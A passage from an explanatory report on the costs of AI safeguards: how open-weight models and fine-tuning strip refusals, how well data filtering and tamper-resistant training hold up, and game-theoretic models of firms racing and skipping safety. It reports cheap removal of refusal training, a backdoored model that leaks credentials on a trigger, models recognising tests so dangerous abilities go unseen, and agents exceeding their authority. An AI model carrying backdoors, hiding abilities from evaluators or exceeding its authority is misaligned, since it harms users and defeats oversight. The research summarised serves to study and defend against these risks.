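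Price is an even more obvious explanation for recent moves to open language models. According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, the digital bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models and says its coding costs fell by 90%. In a Capgemini survey, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of these cheaper models over the next year.

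A firm that switches to an open-weight model to save money also leaves behind the closed developer's classifiers, though it may have had no complaint about them. The developer loses the sale whatever the reason, but making its safeguards more accurate would win back only the customers who left because of refusals.

### Firms that lose safeguards by accident

A firm can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Companies routinely fine-tune an open model on their own documents, merge it with another model or compress it to run on cheaper machines. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that each of these changes can weaken the safeguards while leaving the model's performance on its tasks intact. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* gives a mathematical argument for a similar point about fine-tuning.

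Because performance holds up, the firm may not notice that fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. For example, an insurer might fine-tune a model to answer questions about its policies, check 1,000 answers, find them better than before and put the chatbot on its website. If the insurer never checks whether the chatbot still refuses to help with fraud, it won't learn of the loss until a customer discovers it.

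This firm is worse off than someone who removes the refusals on purpose, because it gains nothing from the extra answers, which it never wanted, but may have to deal with complaints about them. To avoid this, it has to repeat the safety tests after each change, which is a small development tax of its own. Counts of modified models probably miss such cases, since a firm that doesn't know its chatbot has lost its refusals won't label it that way.

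A firm may also download a model that someone else has altered. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise checking a file's cryptographic signature, which confirms that the file is the one the developer published, before testing how the model behaves. Behavioural tests can't replace this check because a hidden change may affect the model's behaviour only in rare circumstances.

### What avoiding the tax still costs

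A user who gives up a closed model for an open one needs hardware, some skill and a willingness to accept a weaker model. The hardware depends on the size of the model. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. A rough estimate of the memory needed just to hold it is the number of parameters times the space each one takes:

- At one byte per parameter, it needs 744 gigabytes, or 24 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each.
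- Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it needs 372 gigabytes, or 12 such cards.
- A small model with 8 billion parameters, compressed in the same way, needs only 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop.

So when Noam Schwartz, the head of Alice, told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 was enough to run a modified model, he can only have meant a small one. People with home computers do catch up eventually. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models of a year earlier or less. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks progress in AI.)

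Users without the hardware can rent it or pay a company to run the model for them, often for less than a closed model would cost. AISI compared advertised prices for a long simulated cyberattack that used 100 million tokens. The attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a company that runs the model can watch its customers and ban them, so someone who wants no oversight needs to control the machine.

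Little of this price difference is alignment tax. The highest share of running costs that Amodei has mentioned for classifiers is 5%. Even if classifiers made up that share of what Anthropic charges, they would account for about $4 of the $39 difference between Opus and GLM-5.2. The rest must come from other things, such as model size and profit margins.

Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removing a model's safeguards used to take more knowledge and persistence but is now much easier for the average person. Most users don't have to remove them themselves, because they can download a copy that somebody else has modified.

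People who download a modified model from a stranger have to trust that stranger. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open models, so that it behaved normally until it received a trigger and then leaked the user's credentials. A model downloaded from a stranger could contain a similar backdoor, and the user would have little chance of noticing.

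In the two-firm example, these costs add up to the 67. If cheaper hardware or better open models lowered that figure to 65, the firms could not raise their prices without losing users. They would then bear the safeguard's full cost of 5 per user, instead of 3.

### How much time safeguards on closed models buy

The largest of these drawbacks is probably that open models are weaker. Several organisations have measured this as a lag, the time it takes an open model to match a closed one after the closed one's release. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

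AISI measured only hacking ability. On 70 short tasks with five attempts each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer such tests. A model may also get stuck in a long attack because it plans badly, not because it lacks hacking skill.

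| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3's hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

The second row comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The estimates differ partly because the organisations ran different tests on different models. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its own methods the gap has narrowed.

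Suppose a company releases a closed model in January with a classifier that blocks help with cyberattacks. If AISI's range holds, attackers will be able to download a similarly capable model without the classifier between May and August, so the classifier would have delayed their access by four to seven months. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion, but a delay of several months still helps if defenders use it.

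In computer security, a company that uses a closed model to find and repair a flaw in March is no longer exposed to that flaw in August. But the repair has to reach users quickly. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

For some other harms, new safeguards on closed models come too late to delay access to the capability. If existing open models can already write convincing scam messages, a safeguard on next year's closed model won't keep that ability from fraudsters. It may still stop people who don't know about open models or can't be bothered to set one up.

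A general lag also doesn't predict when a particular dangerous ability will spread. AISI warns against applying its results to fields other than hacking, so they aren't evidence about biological weapons. AISI also doesn't claim that open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that it saw in April 2026 with two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's later figure suggests that open models hadn't matched it by the summer. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in August, and a lag of six to seven months would put it level with closed models from January or February, before the jump.

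The choice of test can reverse how models rank. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn vulnerabilities into attacks, it scored below both. If the testers used the public version of Fable 5, its safeguards may have sent some CyberGym tasks to a weaker model. Part of GLM-5.3's lead would then come from Fable 5's alignment tax.

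The idea that safeguards only delay harm applies only to misuse by people who could use another model instead. Training that keeps a company's agent from deleting files or exceeding its authority protects that company however many open models there are, and it remains useful after four months.

Finally, the lag will grow if companies with strong models stop publishing the weights. By November 2026 some Chinese developers were becoming more cautious, after their government proposed to ban exports of AI tools capable of serious cyberattacks. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without downloadable weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models. If others do the same, safeguards on closed models will delay misuse for longer, although people can keep using the models they have already downloaded.

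## Can safeguards be made to survive the release of a model's weights?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can cheaply undo its refusal training. Researchers are therefore looking for "tamper-resistant" safeguards, which would add a small one-time cost to the developer's training but be expensive for anyone downstream to remove.

The most durable safeguard so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. On the models researchers have tested, someone can undo this with less than $100 of computing power, although finding suitable data may cost them far more.

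### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a dangerous question but leaves most of what it has learned about the subject in place, so a little fine-tuning is enough to bring the answers back. If the training data left the subject out, anyone modifying the model has to teach it the subject from scratch.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers, from AISI and EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, trained some models on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons. Their full filter has two stages:

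1. A keyword search picks out documents that contain at least two terms from a list. More than 90% of documents pass and need no further check.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and decides which to remove.

The classifier used about 0.83% as much compute as training the model. For a hypothetical $10 million training run, that would be $83,000. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword search found, over 8% of all documents. Even then, the model showed no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

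They then fine-tuned the filtered models on biology papers to see how long the protection lasted. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, where a step is one update of the model's parameters. The filtered models' protection lasted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, so a firm that adapted such a model to its own documents would probably not remove the protection by accident.

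But 10,000 training steps cost only about $50 in rented chips, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The paper treats this as enough to reverse the safeguard, but O'Brien and colleagues say their models resist a run of that length. The $50 is therefore better read as the price of the longest attack O'Brien and colleagues tried.

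Data may be the larger obstacle to modifying a model. The research datasets and tests used in the biology papers cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect material on real weapons to require rarer expertise. But nobody knows how good the data would have to be, so much cheaper data might be enough.

### What happens when the missing data is public

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested a case in which data is not an obstacle. They studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, the effects of mutations, and developers usually release them with open weights.

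The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data. Their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but stayed about as good on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins, most of which are in the public domain, restored the lost performance at a cost of $47 to $79.

At the same prices, the cost for a model with 650 million parameters was about $15. If the cost kept rising roughly in proportion to size, it would reach $5,000 to $8,000 for a model with 300 billion parameters. That would deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group, though the estimate extrapolates far beyond the sizes anyone has tested.

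Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or to the data. Their results suggest that controlling data could help, because their models needed examples from a particular family of viruses to become good at working with that family, and examples from other families were not enough.

### Filtering more finely, and filtering by half

A filter that removes whole documents also removes harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

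At the largest size, the filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering out whole documents instead gave a figure of about 1/30. The finer filter slightly reduced the model's score in biology, which is close to medicine, and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects. Undoing its effect took about 13 times as many tokens as undoing that of a leading method for making a finished model "unlearn" a subject.

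Partial removal seems to achieve much less. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology tests. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways too, but Rathi and Radford also found that even a small rise in a filter's error rate made it much less effective.

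### Supplying the missing information

A user can get around the filter without changing the model, by giving the model a document to read. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well on this open-book test.

The researchers point out that anyone who can find the passage could have read it without the model. This is reassuring when the answer is a single fact, but less so when a task requires combining many papers that a novice would struggle to understand, because the model's help may then matter more than finding the papers.

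Circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, made the models much worse at using the passages they were given. It works well alongside filtering, but no combination held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage.

So the developer pays for the filter, but people can get around it if they have suitable data or the right documents, or if they choose an unfiltered model. The filter also burdens legitimate scientists. A vaccine laboratory that downloads a filtered model gets a weaker one, and has to find the data and pay for fine-tuning itself to add the missing knowledge.

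### Removable modules

Developers could reduce the burden on scientists by training a full version of a model for them and a filtered version for everybody else, but each extra version normally needs another training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues get several versions from a single run in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They add a small module to the model for each sensitive subject, such as virology. Virology text always updates the virology module but updates the rest of the model only some of the time, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. With the module removed, the model does about as badly on virology as one that was never trained on the text.

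Tests of the method covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. One training run produced five versions of the model, which would have taken five runs with filtering. For models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results stayed close to those of filtering.

A developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights and keep the full model on its own servers for approved users. It is less certain how well the published version would resist attempts to restore the deleted knowledge. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a better-equipped adversary to recover part of it.

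*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that also works when some sensitive text is unlabelled, because that text still mostly updates the removable part of the model. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed more of the model's knowledge of biology than filtering did, for the same loss of performance on other subjects.

### Training a model to resist changes

A developer can also leave the knowledge in the model and try to make the refusals harder to remove. One method is to simulate a modifier's fine-tuning during training and adjust the model until its refusals survive. Papers that propose these defences often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested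 them.

The gap probably comes from how hard the testers try. A defence may withstand fine-tuning at one setting and fail at another, and someone modifying a model in practice can keep trying. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models and tried 40 settings for each pairing. They kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities is less dangerous.

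The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. After the most effective tampering, all 21 scored above 0.74. Five of the models had added defences. The researchers tested these using weights published by the defences' inventors, so errors in copying the method can't explain the failures. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the study tested whether models would refuse harmful requests, not whether they lacked the knowledge to answer them. Still, the results give little reason in 2026 to rely on any published defence to preserve refusals.

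The developer spends compute on this training, and users may get a worse model. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known method out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run, and other researchers had found that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Every user would then bear the loss in performance, even though anyone willing to try a few dozen settings could get around the safeguard.

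### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't stop people from modifying its model can still find out how dangerous a modified version would be, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars for computing, who could do a lot of extra training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which nearly eliminated refusals without harming its general abilities, and then trained it further in biology and hacking. OpenAI did not release these versions.

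OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether a modified gpt-oss could reach the "High" level of danger in OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, that level means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The company's safety advisers concluded that it could not. On average, the modified model performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the "High" level.

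The researchers also examined whether releasing gpt-oss would make open models as a whole much more capable in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the worsened gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1. The researchers had not given the other open models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

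Wallace and colleagues warn that comparing each release with the open models already available can hide a gradual rise in danger. Suppose five developers in turn each publish a model that scores 3 points higher on a test of dangerous biology than the best previous open model. Each can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they have raised the score by 15 points.

The result can also go out of date, because the weights stay available while fine-tuning methods improve. Bengio and colleagues add that, more generally, models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a dangerous ability may not show up before release.

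A developer that tests a model by fine-tuning it adversarially before release pays for the tests and, if they go badly, delays or gives up the release. The tests protect the public only if the developer is willing to act on the results. Other developers can avoid both the expense and the risk to the release by not testing, and most seem to have done so. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running such tests.

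### Keeping the weights, or releasing them later

A developer that withholds the weights, as Alibaba did with its latest flagship Qwen model, keeps every safeguard that depends on its own servers, but it loses the users who wanted the weights. These include defenders who need to analyse stolen credentials on their own machines. Those users can avoid the restriction by downloading a competitor's model.

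With staged release, the developer offers the model on its own servers first and publishes the weights some months later, so users who need the weights bear the delay. The developer's safeguards work only until it publishes the weights, but others can use that time to repair the weaknesses that the model can find.

Many customers want the weights only so that they can fine-tune the model. A developer can offer fine-tuning as a service instead, so that customers send in their data and use the resulting model without holding the weights. The developer can then screen the data, add safety training during fine-tuning, repair the model afterwards and test it before the customer gets access. Hossain and colleagues point out that the developer can do none of this once someone else has the weights.

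Researchers have produced training data that passes screening and still makes a model behave harmfully, so the developer also has to test each customised model. The cost of testing rises with every customer. Customers have to pay fees and hand over their data, which a hospital or a bank may not be allowed to do. They can avoid all of this by fine-tuning an open-weight model instead.

### What hosting sites can do

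Hosting sites could make modified copies of a model harder to get. They could remove the copies, hide them from search results or ask users to apply for access. The sites would pay for reviewers and lose some traffic, and researchers who study modified models would have to wait for approval.

Someone with the skill to modify a model can avoid moderation entirely, and others can share copies privately or move to a less strict site. Moderation would mainly affect people who want a ready-made model and won't spend long looking for one. In the example of the two firms, if moderation raised the cost of using the product without safeguards from 67 to 70, both firms could again pass on the full cost of their safeguard.

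Hosting sites can also restrict datasets, which might achieve more than restricting models. Hugging Face hosts the biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used, but only researchers who apply can get access. If data is the main expense in undoing a filter, a freely available dataset could do more damage than another modified model, because people could use it on any filtered model. Restricting data helps only when the material isn't already public, and most protein sequences are.

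### Skills and goals that filtering can't remove

Filtering training data suits a field such as virology, where the dangerous knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. Hacking depends much more on general skill. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to hack, it barely improved. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. A model that gets better at ordinary programming may therefore get better at hacking, and a developer can't filter out programming without ruining the product.

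Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted similar text. That is very different from breaking into a network, so the module doesn't settle this question.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model also doesn't give it the intended goals. An agent that has never read about virology can still delete a customer's files. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for facts but not for tendencies, such as using abusive language or complying with harmful requests. Other researchers had found that filtering toxic text out of training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise it. Rathi and Radford suggest that removing text about how researchers test and monitor models might make a model less able to deceive them, but they have not tested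 this.

Finally, none of these methods can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A filter therefore helps only if the new model would otherwise be more dangerous than existing open models, and only until another developer releases an equally capable model without the filter.

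## When does it pay a competitor to skip the tax?

A developer gains from skipping a safeguard when the money it saves and the customers it wins are worth more than the harm it suffers as a result. In January 2026, Amodei worried that this might soon be true of classifiers against biological weapons, which account for close to 5% of running costs in some models. Nothing required companies to keep them, and he feared a prisoner's dilemma in which each company could lower its costs by removing them.

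### The dilemma as a game

Suppose two developers each earn 10 from a model before paying for a safeguard, which costs 2. A firm that skips the safeguard while its rival pays for it takes business worth 3 from that rival. If either firm skips it, each loses 4 on average, for instance because an accident turns the public against the whole industry. These numbers are invented. The table lists firm 1's earnings first.

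| | Firm 2 pays | Firm 2 skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 pays | 8 and 8 | 1 and 9 |
| Firm 1 skips | 9 and 1 | 6 and 6 |

If firm 2 pays the tax, firm 1 earns 9 by skipping it and 8 by paying. If firm 2 skips, firm 1 earns 6 by skipping and only 1 by paying. Firm 1 therefore skips whatever it expects firm 2 to do, and firm 2 does the same. Each earns 6 when both could have earned 8 by paying, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

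A firm that skips alone gains 5 (2 saved and 3 taken from its rival) and loses 4. Any change that makes the loss larger than the gain ends the dilemma:

- If the harm to each firm rises from 4 to 6, skipping alone earns 7.
- If a lone skipper can take business worth only 1, it also earns 7.
- If a regulator fines every firm that skips 2, a lone skipper again earns 7.

In all three cases a firm does best by paying if its rival pays, and by skipping if its rival skips. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Both firms can settle on paying, but each has to trust the other to pay. With harm of 6, a firm that pays alone ends up with −1, so it should pay only if it is more than 83% sure that its rival will too. A fine of 6 would remove the need for trust, because paying would then be better even against a rival that skips.

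The harm to the firms can also be too small to create a prisoner's dilemma. If it lowers each firm's earnings by only 1, both earn 9 when both skip, so neither would want an agreement to pay the tax, and only outsiders would lose. Some of the misuse that worries Amodei may fit this case better than a prisoner's dilemma. He also calls the problem one of "negative externalities" that no single company can solve.

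Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derived a similar rule for two countries. The country that develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If only one of them hurries, the careful one has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either hurries, both bear a cost c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when:

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

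Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 30% chance of beating one that hurries. If only one country hurries, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. Both countries hurry if the shared loss from hurrying is below 16, and they are in a coordination game if it is above 16.

Repeated play can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two developers in the table choose again every year, and each will skip the tax for good if the other ever does. A developer that skips gains 1 this year and loses 2 in every later year, so it should keep paying if it values next year's money at least a third as much as this year's. But the threat works only if each developer can see whether the other is skipping. Abraham and colleagues add that cooperation is harder to sustain when AGI may arrive soon, because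 its arrival leaves no later rounds in which to punish a developer that skips.

### Racing to the Precipice

Firms can also cut safety a little at a time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race of this kind between n teams:

1. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu).
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
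3. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI.
4. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at an enmity of 1 it would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more in the race than cutting corners.

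If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses:

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

Suppose one of n teams cuts its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(ne), or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

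If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of Δ and enmity e, it can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e without being overtaken. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.2 and would get less than 0.2 from winning. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the runner-up, so it doesn't try to overtake.

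The following chances of disaster come from putting numbers into the formulas:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, and so does greater hostility. But adding teams can make a disaster less likely when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

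The danger is also greater when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities than when they know neither. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that knows its rival is close does the same. It can be more or less dangerous for teams to know their rivals' capabilities than to know only their own, depending on enmity and how much skill matters, as the last two rows show.

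The result about information is the least certain of these. Later work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that making capabilities public usually reduces risk, except in a fiercely competitive race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory (cited in Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*).

### Dividing spending between safety and performance

Armstrong and colleagues give each team its capability by chance, whereas real developers have to buy it. In the model that Jensen and colleagues built, each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s):

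$$p = B X_p^{\beta} \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

Here p is the system's performance, and a firm's chance of winning is its share of the firms' total performance. The variable s is the odds that the firm avoids causing a disaster, so an s of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. A and B measure how productive the firm is. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance grow with the computing power used for them. The parameter θ (theta) measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so a high θ means a large safety tax.

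Cheaper computing power lets firms afford more of everything, but Jensen and colleagues find that whether it makes them safer depends on θ. When the firms are identical, more expensive computing power increases safety if and only if θ > α/β, which means that safety can't keep up with the growth in performance.

Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, and that a fall in price leads a firm to buy four times as much computing power for each purpose. Its performance doubles. Its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 4 to the power (α − θβ):

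- If θ is 2, the odds halve from 4 to 2, and the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 80% to 67%.
- If θ is 0.5, the odds rise from 4 to about 5.7, and the chance rises to 85%.

This example keeps the division of spending fixed, while firms in the full model can change it. Jensen and colleagues checked their results by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them. A government would need to know θ to decide from this result whether to tax or subsidise chips, and nobody has measured θ for a frontier model.

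Whether skipping the tax pays also depends on the size of a firm's lead. A firm so far ahead that nobody can catch it has no reason to cut safety. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, his summary of the work, Jensen warns that a small lead can be worse than none, because the firm behind may cut safety to catch up. For the same reason, a modest subsidy to a slightly more careful firm can reduce safety overall.

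### When both firms would suffer the disaster

In the two-firm table, enough shared harm makes paying worthwhile. Tan (2025, revised 2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, no amount of shared harm will stop it. Two players are ready to deploy AGI, and each can go first (L) or let the other do so (F):

$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

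V is the value of a working AGI and S is the share of it that goes to the player who waits. The AGI is safe with probability π, and otherwise both players lose D. Deploying costs I.

In one example, the first player to deploy has an 80% chance of safely winning a prize of 20 and a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs each player 100. Deploying costs 8, and second place gets nothing. Going first is worth 16 − 20 − 8 = −12. Waiting while the other player deploys is worth −20, so each player would rather go first, even though it expects a net loss from doing so. If the disaster costs 1,000 instead, going first is worth −192 and waiting −200. The difference is still 8, because the disaster costs both players the same whoever deploys.

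Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 10 to 35 when the disaster causes a loss of 100, and from 10 to 260 when the loss is 1,000. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of prizes for which both players race despite an expected loss.

Whether a player should go first depends on what happens if it waits. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy at once, with the same chance of disaster. If the rival would hold back too, waiting would be worth 0 and going first would make no sense. If the rival would deploy only after raising the chance of safety to 95%, a player that waited would lose 5, which is better than losing 12 by going first. But if a player thinks its rival's system is only 70% safe, it expects to lose 30 by waiting. In that case, a larger disaster would give it even more reason to hurry, and Tan suggests that some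 AI companies justify racing in this way.

The result also depends on the winner taking nearly the whole prize. With the numbers above, the suicide region disappears once second place is worth about 42% of the prize. Customers can already choose between similar models from several developers, so today's market is closer to a race with a shared prize than to Tan's.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by modeling two firms that can speed up, pause and respond to each other at any time. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it becomes possible when the most capable system gets ahead of safety research. The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high they hold back to let safety research catch up, even though they care only about profit. When the risk is in between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other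 to do.

Suppose profits grow by 5% a year when both firms race and by 3% when both keep pace with safety research. If racing brings a constant risk of disaster, that risk must exceed 2% a year before the firms would prefer a joint slowdown. Below that, as in the table with harm of 1, neither firm would gain from an agreement to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by breaking an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues found that it was safer for teams not to know about each other's progress, but the teams in their model choose only once and never have to monitor whether a rival keeps an agreement.

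### How much of a lead a delay uses up

In some of these models, a firm's lead affects how much safety work it can do without losing that lead. Suppose a leading firm and its rival each need two months of safety work before release. The table shows the leader's position if it does the work.

| Lead before the safety work | If the rival does the work too | If the rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | Four months ahead | Two months ahead |
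| One month | One month ahead | One month behind |

The firm with a four-month lead loses two months of sales if it pays the tax, but it still releases first whatever its rival does. If the firm with a one-month lead pays, it releases first only if its rival pays too. Closely matched firms therefore have the most reason to skip the tax, and even a delay of ordinary length can matter to them. GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation made OpenAI's customers wait up to seven weeks longer for an improved model, which is longer than a one-month lead.

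It is uncertain how much a firm loses by releasing a product second. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that the first firm may win customers who find it hard to switch, and may secure scarce data and staff. But a later firm can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some markets this is worth more. AI development may also have no end point. A firm that is a month behind with one model can then overtake with the next, so the delay loses it sales but not the chance to lead.

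### Is the tax large enough to lose a race?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that thorough safety testing costs far too little to make the United States lose its lead over China. He is replying to some American analysts who have argued that the country can't test thoroughly and keep its lead.

He started from an estimate that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which he equated to a lead of one to two years. The laws then under discussion mainly required large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test their models for dangerous abilities. He estimated that testing would cost about $25 million and training GPT-6 at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total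 closer to 1%. He added another 1% for future rules, such as outside audits.

A 2% cost increase would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, that loss is worth roughly three to six days.

One reply is that the rules could become much stricter. Alexander concedes that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such rules. If each added 10% to the original cost, training would cost twice as much and the advantage would fall from tenfold to fivefold. By his own conversion of that advantage into time, this would shorten the lead by about four to seven months. He answers that selling advanced American chips to China would do more damage, reducing the advantage to about twofold, and that some opponents of safety rules support those sales.

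A stronger reply is that a percentage of training costs is a poor measure of delay. Two months of safety work delays a company by two months, however many chips it owns. The US lead may also be shorter than Alexander thought, since CAISI estimated that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was only about eight months behind. One two-month delay would leave the United States ahead, but several might not.

Alexander accepts that some regulation could hurt the United States in its competition with China. He thinks China hopes to win by using AI in factories, drones and public services rather than by training the best model. Rules that burden every hospital or small business using AI could therefore hurt the United States more than rules for a few large developers. Safety rules that require stronger security might even help the country, because they would make it harder for Chinese spies to steal a model.

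On balance, his argument is convincing for the modest rules he had in mind. It doesn't cover voluntary pauses or long programmes of alignment research, and it has little bearing on competition between American companies, none of which has a tenfold advantage over its closest rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a different objection to skipping safety for a lead, which is that racing makes a side's opponents more likely to race too.

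### Does a careless firm bear the harm?

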